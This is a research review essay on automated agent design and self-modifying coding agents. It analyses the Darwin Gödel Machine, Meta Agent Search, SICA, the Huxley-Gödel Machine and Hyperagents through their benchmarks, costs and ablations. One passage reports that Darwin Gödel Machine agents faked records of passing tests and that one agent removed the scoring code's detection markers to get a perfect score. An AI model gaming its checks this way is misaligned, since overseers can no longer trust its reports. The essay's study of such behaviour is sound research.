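If GPT-4o builds on its earlier designs, the archive should make its later ones better. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) tested this in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, using the same four benchmarks and again with GPT-4o as proposer and GPT-3.5 as executor. They ran each search three times for 30 rounds, starting from seven hand-designed agents, and varied only which agents GPT-4o was given before each proposal. One version gave it the whole archive, as in the original method. Another gave it only the seven starting agents, so it could not learn from its own designs. The third gave it the seven best agents so far. The table gives average scores on held-out questions.

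| Domain | Best starting agent | Whole archive | Starting agents only | Best seven so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Mathematics | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| Multi-task questions | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Graduate science | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

GPT-4o did worse when shown the whole archive than when shown none of its own earlier designs, by an average of 3.7 points. Most of that gap comes from mathematics, where results varied a good deal between runs. Without mathematics, it shrinks to 1.3 points. El and colleagues prefer showing the model the best seven designs, which gave slightly higher scores on the search set but did no better on held-out questions than showing it none of its own.

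Keeping the best of thirty independent proposals from GPT-4o worked at least as well as a search with a memory, which undercuts the claim that later agents build on earlier ones. The new agents do outperform the starting agents in reading and mathematics, but the gains seem to come from sampling and testing many designs, and there is no sign that they compound.

The study also found the pattern that Hu and colleagues had explained by knowledge, with clear gains in reading and mathematics and almost none in science. In each version, the three runs produced 90 agents, and El and colleagues counted the search-set questions that at least one of them answered correctly. In mathematics the share was 89% to 95%, although the best single agents averaged only 41% to 57% on those questions. The answers are numbers, which are hard to guess, so GPT-3.5 could evidently solve nearly all of these problems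 under some scaffold. That fits the idea that errors held it back, not missing knowledge, but it doesn't show that the scaffolds were necessary, because nobody ran a starting agent 90 times for comparison. The science share, 92% to 94%, is almost no evidence of knowledge, because the questions have four options and 90 blind guesses would almost certainly include the right one.

### When the search pays for itself

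El and colleagues also asked how many questions an agent must answer before its design cost is worth paying. If the search costs C₀, each question costs c, and the agent answers a share p of n questions correctly, then

cost per correct answer = (C₀ + n × c) / (n × p)

As n grows, the design cost spreads over more questions and the figure falls towards c/p. A designed agent can therefore break even only if its c/p is lower than that of the best starting agent, which has no design cost. Suppose the starting agent costs 1 cent per question and gets 60% right. A new agent that gets 75% right must cost less than 1.25 cents per question to ever break even.

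The designed agents broke even only on reading comprehension and the multi-task questions, at about 15,000 questions each, and only when GPT-4o saw just the starting agents. Even in mathematics, where the score rose by about a third, from 38.4 to 51.8, they never broke even, so the cost per question must have risen by more than a third. However, the calculation treats every correct answer as equally valuable, and someone who needs the extra correct answers may be willing to pay more for them.

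### Later comparisons

Two teams with competing methods reran Meta Agent Search with a newer executor, GPT-4o-mini, and found that its agents scored lower than a single direct call to the model. In *AFlow* (2024), the agents averaged 67.2 over six benchmarks, against 72.8 for a direct call and 76.0 for self-consistency. In *HierFlow* (2026), the corresponding averages over five benchmarks were 69.7, 72.2 and 73.7. Both teams had little reason to tune a rival's method well. The results are also odd, because the original archive contains self-consistency, and a search that could return its best starting agent should not end far below it. They suggest that the gains from Meta Agent Search are fragile, but they don't show that GPT-4o-mini had no further capability to elicit.

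More recently, in *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the design job to coding agents running on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Each had 12 or 24 hours to build an agent for a weaker executor, either Qwen3-8B or Claude Haiku 4.5. The baseline was a minimal agent on reasoning tasks and an established hand-built scaffold on coding and command-line tasks. Only 5 of 39 combinations of model and benchmark beat the baseline on average. The clearest success was Claude Opus 4.7's agent for Terminal-Bench, a set of long command-line tasks, which scored 39.3% against 32.6% for the best hand-built scaffold.

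Lu and colleagues found that the best designs on the reasoning tasks generated many answers in parallel and chose by majority vote, with refinements such as varied prompts and code execution. None of these designs used an elaborate structure such as a tree search or a planner that directs workers. The archive already included an agent that voted over several answers when Hu and colleagues began their search in 2024.

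## The Darwin Gödel Machine: what the rise from 20% to 50% shows

The Darwin Gödel Machine combines a program that rewrites its own code, as in STOP, with an archive of earlier versions, as in Meta Agent Search. Zhang and colleagues applied it to coding agents. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, while the base model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same. How strongly this 30-point gain suggests that scaffolds create capability depends largely on how good the scaffold was at the start.

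The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, because whether a new tool helps a coding agent depends on the model's training and on the task. Their system instead tests each change on a benchmark. Even a proof would leave the question of new capability open. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that proving a change improves a system by some measure is different from proving that the system can now solve a task that was out of its reach.

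### How the system makes a new agent

The search begins with one coding agent. It has a short prompt and two tools: a shell for running commands, and an editor that can only show or overwrite a whole file. Each round then has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up like a request to a software engineer.
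3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carries out the request by editing its own code. The result is a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is low.

The weight that the system gives each possible parent is

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the agent's score and n is the number of its offspring that can edit code. With no offspring, an agent that scores 50% has a weight of 0.5, and one that scores 20% has a weight of about 0.05. Once the stronger agent has nine working offspring, its weight also falls to 0.05, and the system picks the two about equally often. Weak agents therefore always have some chance of producing the next version.

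In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 analyses the agent's records and decides what to change, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the code. Zhang and colleagues describe the agent as analysing its own records, but they chose o1 for that job because it reasoned better than the other models available. Some of the ideas may therefore depend on knowledge or reasoning that Claude 3.5 Sonnet lacked.

The prompt also includes the benchmark's hidden tests for the failed task, which the agent never sees, so o1 could in principle have passed answers on to the agent. But o1 was instructed to propose improvements that would help with any code, and Zhang and colleagues found no hard-coded solutions when they inspected the results.

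Tests are expensive, so the system runs them in stages. On SWE-bench Verified, each new agent first attempts 10 tasks, which check that it can edit code at all. If it passes, it attempts 50 more. It goes on to another 140, for a total of 200, only if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive. Testing one agent on 60 tasks costs about $350. A full run of 80 rounds took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

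### The six changes in the best agent

The best SWE-bench agent differs from the seed by six changes. In the order in which Zhang and colleagues print them:

1. The agent checks its patch (the set of edits it submits). If the patch is empty or alters only test files, it tries again, up to three attempts in all.
2. The editor can show a chosen range of lines.
3. The editor replaces one string of text with another and no longer overwrites whole files.
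4. When the conversation becomes too long for the model, the agent summarises the older part and continues.
5. The agent writes up to three patches, runs the project's existing tests on each, and has a model choose the best.
6. Each new attempt includes the earlier patches and their test results in the prompt. The model now chooses only between patches with equal test scores.

The agent that introduced the third change scored 40.5%. By then the agent had a better editor and a retry for useless patches, and it had made about two-thirds of the 30-point gain. The last three changes added 9.5 points, and two of them make several attempts at each task, a form of test-time scaling.

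The editor changes didn't let the agent do anything it couldn't do before. The seed agent could run any shell command, including a one-line command to replace a string, and the description of its shell tool included instructions for printing lines 10 to 25 of a file. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could in principle have worked this way from the start, but it did much better when the editor made small edits the normal method, which fits the definition of a latent capability.

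The details of the tool may matter too. Another agent in the archive also gained finer editing but scored only 23.3%. Its editor kept the whole-file command, added separate modes for lines and for pieces of text, and rejected edits that changed a file too much, for instance by rewriting its first three lines. Zhang and colleagues compare this agent with the one that scored 40.5% to show how much depends on how an idea is implemented. The comparison isn't clean, however, because only the higher-scoring agent could also view a range of lines.

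Human programmers wrote some of the parts that the search used. The fifth change relies on score_tie_breaker, a function that picks the best of several patches, which the seed's main file already imported. The seed also had functions for running a project's tests and scoring the results. So the search connected existing parts and did not invent the idea of having a model choose among patches.

The first change is also narrower than its description suggests. The code treats a file as a test only if its path begins with "tests/" or "test_", or ends with "_test.py". It would treat "package/tests/test_io.py", for example, as ordinary source code. This flaw would rarely have shown up in the first 60 tasks, because they all come from Django and Sphinx, which keep their tests in a top-level folder.

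### Scores on small samples

The 50.0% score is based on 200 tasks from only three Python projects, and about three-quarters of the tasks are from Django. The search also used these tasks to choose between agents, so the score is not a held-out result.

The Polyglot experiment gives an idea of how much this matters. In it, o3-mini solved the exercises and Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the scaffold. On the 50 exercises in the search set, the score rose 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%. When Zhang and colleagues tested the seed and the best agent on the full benchmark of 225 exercises, the gain was smaller, at 16.5 points, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

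The full benchmark includes the 50 search exercises, so the gain on new ones was probably even smaller. If both agents repeated their earlier scores on those 50, the evolved agent solved about 50 of the other 175 (29%) and the seed agent about 25 (14%). On this estimate, the evolved agent doubled the seed's score on exercises not used in the search, but the gain was about 14 points, compared with 24 on the search exercises.

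As in Meta Agent Search, choosing the top scorer on a small sample inflates its score. If ten agents each have a 30.7% chance of solving each exercise, the best of them will score about 41% on average in a test of 50 exercises, by luck alone. Zhang and colleagues ran the Polyglot search three times and got an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The method evidently works repeatedly, but every run picks its winner this way, so the average is inflated too. The SWE-bench score should be less inflated, since it is based on 200 tasks and few agents reached the 200-task stage.

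Agents can also raise a score by cheating. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, describes agents that faked a record of passing tests they had never run. When the team asked the system to reduce this behaviour in a separate experiment, one new agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect the faking. The SWE-bench results are less exposed to this problem, because a fake record may mislead the agent but does not affect the hidden tests that grade its patch.

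### Results with parts of the system removed

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system. The last column gives the share of new SWE-bench agents that could still edit code.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 exercises) | Agents able to edit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Seed agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |
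| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

In the second version, the original agent proposes every change, using its whole-file editor. A better editor helps later agents solve tasks but doesn't help write further changes. This arrangement resembles Meta Agent Search and produced 19 of the 30 points, so most of the gain did not require an agent that modifies itself.

Self-modification may explain the other 11 points. An agent with a better editor should be less likely to break its own code, and more of the full system's agents remained able to edit. The SWE-bench comparison is uneven, though, because the full system cost about $22,000 and the version with a fixed proposer about $10,000 for the same number of rounds. The cheaper version might have improved further with the same budget, but its gains had tapered off after the early rounds. The Polyglot evidence is somewhat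 stronger, because 28% is far below the 40.7% the full system averaged over three runs. Successors such as the system in *Hyperagents* (2026) test whether these improvements compound.

Without an archive, the system barely improved on SWE-bench and did not improve at all on Polyglot. Each new agent replaced the previous one as long as it could still edit code, so a bad change stayed in place and made later improvements harder. STOP had the same weakness. Always building on the best agent so far avoids this problem, and this alone brought the score to 39.7%. More than half of the archive's benefit came from not losing good agents. The remaining 10 points may come from building on weaker agents too, since two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

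### Other models, benchmarks and languages

Zhang and colleagues ran their two best agents on other models and on each other's benchmark. The Polyglot scores below are for the full set of exercises.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Seed scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
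| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.7 |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% | 4.5 |

The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most informative. It scored one point lower than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the seed scaffold but 9.5 points higher in the evolved one. Both models ran in the same evolved scaffold, so the lead must come from the models themselves. Testing only in the seed scaffold would have suggested that the newer model was no better at fixing bugs. The search never used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it could not have tuned the scaffold to that model's particular strengths.

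Sakana AI concludes that the system discovers general improvements rather than tricks for one model. The SWE-bench transfer results support this, but the Polyglot gains of 1.3 and 1.2 points do not, because each amounts to about three extra exercises out of 225, which is well within the noise. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless treat them as further evidence that the improvements transfer.

The Polyglot gain probably came from fixing a problem that mainly affected o3-mini. In the seed scaffold, o3-mini scored 14.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.0%. The evolved scaffold, which runs tests after each attempt and gives the model the errors before the next one, raised o3-mini to 30.7%, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's original score. The Claude models may already have been checking their work this way on their own. If the scaffold had contained a program that did the hard part of the exercises, it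 should have helped them too.

Transfer between the two benchmarks was also uneven. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, about the size of the standard error. Most Polyglot exercises ask for new code in a single file, so a search on them is less likely to improve how an agent edits large projects.

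In another test, the search used only Polyglot's Python exercises. The resulting agent still did far better than the seed agent in languages such as C++ and Rust, though slightly worse than the agent from the search on all languages. The changes evidently did not depend on Python. Later studies have tested transfer across more models.

### The weak starting point

The main objection to the headline result is that the seed scaffold was unusually poor. In October 2024, about six months before the Darwin Gödel Machine results, Anthropic published a scaffold for the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had a simple prompt, a shell and an editor that replaces strings, and it solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified. After 80 rounds and $22,000, the search reached about the level of this existing, human-written scaffold. The agent it produced also needed up to three attempts per task, while Anthropic's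 agent worked on each task until the model ended the run.

The two scores come from different sets of tasks, since Anthropic used all 500 and the best evolved agent attempted 200. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent with a human-written scaffold, scored 53.0% on all 500 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Zhang and colleagues calculated that it scored 51.0% on their 200. Their selection was therefore no easier than the full benchmark, at least for OpenHands, which did as well as the evolved agent on the same tasks.

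OpenHands was not much more elaborate than Anthropic's scaffold. Ganhotra (2024), in *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, found that the two shared a prompt and an editor and differed mainly in a short system message and the description of the shell. Yet OpenHands solved 60 tasks that Anthropic's agent missed, and missed 40 that Anthropic's agent solved. Since the outcomes of two nearly identical scaffolds differed on a fifth of the tasks, scores of 49%, 50% and 51% are effectively the same result.

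The evolved editor also closely resembles Anthropic's. Both replace text only if it occurs exactly once in the file, and both call the old and new text old_str and new_str. Both also name the replacement command str_replace and the option for viewing part of a file view_range. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* documents view_range, and Willison (2025), in *13th March 2025*, lists str_replace among the tool's commands and notes that the tool resembles one Anthropic had released earlier. So many shared names are unlikely to be a coincidence. The models probably knew this design, or code based on it, from their training.

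The seed resembles Anthropic's scaffold too. Its description of the shell matches, line for line, the text that Ganhotra quotes from Anthropic. In effect, the search began with something like Anthropic's scaffold, but with a shorter prompt and a much cruder editor. By the time the search had restored the missing parts of the editor, about two-thirds of the gain had appeared.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows the same pattern. The notes *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* give Anthropic's own score as 63.7% on 489 of the tasks, or 70.3% with many parallel attempts and a ranking step. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, the scaffold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a shell, a string-replacement editor and a planning tool. The evolved scaffold scored 59.5%, about four points below the 63.7%, and that gap is roughly the standard error for samples of this size.

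| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| Evolved | 50.0% (200 tasks) | 59.5% (200 tasks) |
| Anthropic's, without extra attempts | 49% (500 tasks) | 63.7% (489 tasks) |

The size of a gain depends on the starting point as well as the search. Zhang and colleagues chose a simple seed so that any improvement would be easy to see. That choice is reasonable for showing that the search works, but it means the 30-point gain mostly measures the distance between a poor scaffold and an ordinary good one. A search that began with Anthropic's scaffold would be a much better test of whether self-modification can take a model beyond what people already get from it.

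### The case in the system's favour

In the result's favor, nobody told the Darwin Gödel Machine which tools to build. Anthropic says its staff put a lot of effort into their tools, tested several ways of specifying edits, and found string replacement the most reliable. The system reached a similar design by reading failed runs and testing changes. Automating that work is useful even if the final scaffold is no better than a human one.

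The search had a strong hint, because the description of the seed's editor states that it does not support viewing or editing part of a file. Any model that read the code would have seen that these two features were missing, and the second and third changes added them. The system still had to implement them well and detect that they helped, and the failure of the other editor shows that this was not automatic.

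Polyglot's developer uses the benchmark mainly to evaluate Aider, a popular coding agent written by people. On the 50 Polyglot exercises, the seed agent scored lower than Aider, and the best evolved agent scored far higher than Aider. This is the best evidence that the system can do more than match human-written scaffolds.

However, the comparison favours the evolved agent in two ways. The search had selected it on those same 50 exercises. Aider's usual Polyglot test also lets the agent see the hidden test results once and try again, but Zhang and colleagues removed that second attempt for both agents. A scaffold can also beat Aider without extending what o3-mini can do, if Aider was not getting the most out of the model.

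The self-modifying version's advantage over the version with a fixed proposer has a similar limitation. It suggests that a search is more productive when agents edit themselves. But on SWE-bench, neither version scored higher than human-written scaffolds had with the same model, so that comparison provides no evidence that self-modification raises the limit on what the model can do.

Zhang and colleagues accept this limit, writing that the system "is inherently limited by the capabilities of the underlying FM" (foundation model, their term for the base model). They leave open whether a longer run would eventually overtake the best commercial agents, which were still ahead. To get past the limit, they propose letting the system rewrite its own training script and update the model, so the weights would no longer be frozen.

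## The Huxley-Gödel Machine and Hyperagents: whether self-improvement compounds

A self-modifying agent solves tasks and also writes the next version of itself. Benchmark scores measure how well it solves tasks. Self-improvement compounds only if each version also gets better at writing the next one, so that early gains make later gains larger or easier to achieve. A frozen model might then go far beyond what it managed in its seed scaffold. If the search is only finding a limited set of available fixes, its gains should shrink as fewer remain.

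### Fifteen rounds of the Self-Improving Coding Agent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, hoped that the gains of their system, SICA, would compound, since a better coding agent should also be better at editing its own code. In each round, the best agent so far reads the records of earlier versions, picks an improvement and writes the next version. Half of an agent's rating comes from its benchmark scores, a quarter from low cost and a quarter from short running time. The agent ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 15 rounds cost about $7,000.

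On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 17% to 53%, but unevenly. It was 44% in round 12, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. The standard error on 50 tasks is about 7 points, so the score from any single round is unreliable. The average score was 24% over rounds 1 to 5, 38% over rounds 6 to 10 and 44% over rounds 11 to 15. The gains were slowing, although one run is weak evidence of a trend.

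Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of SICA's early improvement to faster file editing and lower running costs. Each agent had five minutes per task, and the seed agent could edit a file only by overwriting it, a problem that an agent can fix only once. The researchers also found that early ideas shaped later ones. An agent that began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, tended to propose variations on it.

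In a separate run on competition mathematics and graduate science questions, SICA barely improved. OpenAI's o3-mini, which the agent could consult, scored by itself 87% and 79% on the two sets, while the whole agent started at an average of 76%. In many runs the main agent passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some reasoning steps that SICA later added interrupted the reasoning o3-mini had learned in training.

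### Agents with modest scores and strong descendants

SICA always builds on its best agent, and the Darwin Gödel Machine favours high scorers. Both rely on the assumption that high-scoring agents will have good descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants. The correlation was 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified, and 0.27 and 0.38 respectively on Polyglot. They call this weak relationship the metaproductivity-performance mismatch, where metaproductivity means an agent's potential to lead to better agents. Some of the weakness must come from noise, because scores from a few dozen tests are imprecise.

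Their alternative is to judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity, or CMP, is the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], taken over all agents a′ in the clade of a

Here U is an agent's success rate on the tasks. Nobody can know this value during the search, so the system estimates it from the tests it has run so far:

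estimated CMP(a) = S / (S + F)

S and F are the total numbers of tests that the agents in the clade have passed and failed. Suppose agent A passes 10 of 20 tests, and its three children pass 4, 5 and 6 of 20 each. A's estimate is 25/80, or 31%. Agent B passes 8 of 20, but its children pass 10, 11 and 12, so B's estimate is 41/80, or 51%. B is therefore the better parent by the new measure, although SICA would select A.

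The estimate is an average over descendants, although the definition concerns the best one. The search narrows this difference by testing strong agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

After Wang and colleagues removed the tests from the branch containing the best descendant, the estimate correlated with that descendant's score at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. These figures weight each agent by its number of tests. Without the weights, the SWE-bench figure falls to 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44. The comparison also mixes different search trees, because SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine both use an agent's own score as the predictor and would have the same correlation on the same tree.

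A high CMP doesn't show that an agent is good at modifying itself. Descendants inherit their ancestor's code, so if an agent gains a good editing tool, its whole clade will score well even if no member is better at writing the next version. A search guided by CMP could work well even if self-improvement doesn't compound.

### How the Huxley-Gödel Machine searches

The system decides at each step whether to create an agent or to test an existing one on a single task:

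1. It creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.
2. To choose the parent, it draws a random number for each agent from a distribution based on the clade's passes and failures, and takes the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide distribution, so it sometimes wins. This method is called Thompson sampling.
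3. If it isn't time for a new agent, the system chooses an agent to test in the same way, using only that agent's own record.
4. At the end, it returns the agent with the best cautious estimate of its success rate, which makes it harder for an agent to win through luck on a few tests.

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true CMP could reproduce the decisions of the theoretical Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that searching for proofs uses no resources, and that every modification uses the same amount. It doesn't cover the estimate of CMP the real system uses.

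The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper compared the three systems from the same seed agent, with up to 800 tests each. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 wrote the changes to the agents and GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. On Polyglot, a large Qwen3-Coder model wrote the changes and a smaller one attempted the exercises. The experiments cost about $5,000 in total.

| System | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
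|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified is two tasks out of 60, and the search had used those same tasks. The reduction in computing time is much clearer, though some of it probably comes from running tests and modifications in parallel, which doesn't depend on the new measure.

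In a larger run, the system used all 500 tasks and 8,000 tests, and the agent's score with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. To see whether the gain held on new tasks, Wang and colleagues tested the agents on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, after removing the tasks that also appear in SWE-bench Verified. On the remaining 207, the seed agent scored 34.8%, the evolved agent 40.1% and SWE-agent, a leading human-built scaffold, 39.6%, all with GPT-5 mini. The evolved agent solved about 11 more tasks than the seed and one more than SWE-agent.

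With the larger GPT-5, the evolved agent scored 48.8% and the best officially checked human-built agent scored 48.3%, again a difference of one task. Wang and colleagues describe this as human-level agent design. But the human-built agent ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, and they give no score for the seed agent with GPT-5, so the result doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the search produced an agent that scored close to those with good human-written scaffolds.

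These comparisons don't show whether the later agents were better at self-modification. One evolved agent did change how it edits itself, by making several modifications in a single step, but Wang and colleagues describe this only as an interesting finding. A direct test would give the seed agent and an evolved agent the same program to improve.

### Hyperagents: an improver that can edit itself

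*Hyperagents*, which appeared in March 2026, includes such a test. It starts from a limitation of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a model proposes each change in response to a handwritten prompt that the evolving agent can't edit. The design also depends on the tasks being coding tasks, because getting better at coding helps the agent edit itself, an advantage it wouldn't gain from getting better at writing poetry, for example.

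*Hyperagents* combines a task agent, which solves tasks, and a meta agent, which proposes changes, in one editable program. The meta agent does the same job as the improver in STOP, so this section uses "improver" for both. The improver can rewrite its own prompts, tools, memory and control code as well as the task agent's. The base models, the tests, the number of rounds and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed. At the start, the improver's main instruction is one sentence telling it to modify any part of the codebase.

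On coding, the editable improver gave no advantage. Using the same models and number of rounds as the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system with the editable improver raised its score on the 50 Polyglot search exercises from 14% to 34%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 38%. On the full benchmark, its score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The researchers then ran a joint search on two other domains, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing the changes. In paper review, GPT-4o reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the scoring rule that a simulated four-legged robot learns from. During the search, the robot had to learn to walk forward, and the held-out task was to get its body as high as possible. The table gives median held-out scores over five runs.

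| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Full Hyperagents system | 71.0% | 0.372 |
| Improver kept in its initial form | 0% | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, prompt adapted by hand | 59.0% | 0.348 |
| Existing human-built solution | 63.0% | 0.348 |

The initial agent's score of zero in paper review exaggerates the gain, because its answers were not in the required format. The paper acknowledges this as an interface failure. One version that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so roughly 50 of the 71 points come from giving valid answers and about 20 from better judgement.

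The same problem affects the comparison with the fixed-improver version, which shows that the initial improver, with its one-sentence instruction, usually couldn't fix the format within 100 rounds. The joint search made this harder, because an agent that failed a short preliminary test in one domain got no full evaluation in either. A more demanding comparison uses the Darwin Gödel Machine with a prompt the researchers had adapted by hand. Hyperagents scored higher in both domains, but neither difference was statistically significant. The system had learned to guide its own search about as well as a human-written prompt could.

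The evolved improvers kept score histories and notes on what had worked. According to the notes from one run, version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but rejected too many papers, and version 66 over-corrected and accepted 94%. The next version got stricter criteria.

### Moving the improver to a new domain

To find out whether these habits help elsewhere, the researchers moved improvers from the joint search to a new domain, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each improver and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader. Their measure is

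imp@50 = (score of the best grader produced in 50 rounds) − (score of the starting grader)

They also needed a way to choose which agents to move. For each agent i, they calculated a growth score, the average over its descendants j of

(score of j − score of i) × 0.6^d

where d is the number of generations between them. Subtracting the agent's own score removes much of what its descendants simply inherited, which the CMP estimate does not do. The researchers then moved either the improver, the task agent, both or neither.

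| Part moved | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0.01, 0, 0, 0.13 | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0, 0, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

This is good evidence that a scaffold can become better at producing scaffolds, and that the skill carries over. The old and new improvers used the same models and started from the same grader, yet every run with the new one gained at least 0.55. Improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gain in a similar test.

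However, the starting grader also scored zero because of its output format. An improver that had learned to check the format would make a large gain almost at once, even if it had learned nothing subtler about improving agents.

Longer runs suggest that the transferred improver provides little more than a head start. When it kept editing itself for 200 rounds, the best graders reached a median of 0.64, compared with 0.61 after 200 rounds without transfer. The difference was not statistically significant, although five runs could easily miss a small effect. The frozen improver had already reached 0.63 in 50 rounds, so the longer run with self-modification added almost nothing.

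One further experiment started with a grader that already worked, the human-written ProofAutoGrader, which scored 0.67. With a moved improver, the system raised this to 0.70 over 200 rounds. On the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. With no format problem to fix, the gain was much smaller. The researchers report no matching run with the initial improver, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the moved improver.

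Hyperagents also reports an experiment in which the system could rewrite its rule for choosing parent agents, starting from random choice. The system adopted standard methods that balance promising agents against untried ones. The average score over paper review and robot design was 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the system's own rules and 0.53 with the handwritten rule, but these differences could be due to chance.

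### What the progress curves can show

*Hyperagents* reports that improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds and that its results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. But a plateau doesn't rule out compounding. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proves that if a score can't exceed 100% and every round raises it, the gains must eventually shrink towards zero, because their total can't exceed the gap between the starting score and 100%.

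Gains can shrink even while the improver is getting better. Suppose the most a model can score is 60%, the seed scores 20%, and the improver closes 10% of the remaining gap in the first round. If the share it closes then grows by a tenth each round, to 11%, then 12.1%, the first four gains will be 4.00, 3.96, 3.88 and 3.75 points, so the score curve flattens from the start.

An accelerating curve can also mislead. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) describe a system whose agents share their records with one another. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 71.0%. Progress was especially fast in the middle and late rounds, which they attribute partly to accumulated experience. But after 20 of the 30 rounds, they replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, both for solving tasks and for editing the agents. Their version of the Darwin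 Gödel Machine switched models at the same stage and reached 56.7%, so the comparison between the systems is reasonably fair, but the late rise in either curve is poor evidence of compounding.

A more informative test would take improvers from several points in one search, such as rounds 0, 50, 100 and 200, and give each the same working agent and the same budget. If self-improvement compounds, the later improvers should keep doing better. *Hyperagents* compares only the initial improver with one evolved improver from each run, which can show that the skill improved but not whether it kept improving. *Audit the Scaffold* proposes a related experiment, which nobody has yet run, that would freeze the model, add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, and measure both the gain per round and the number of tasks the agent can solve given many attempts.

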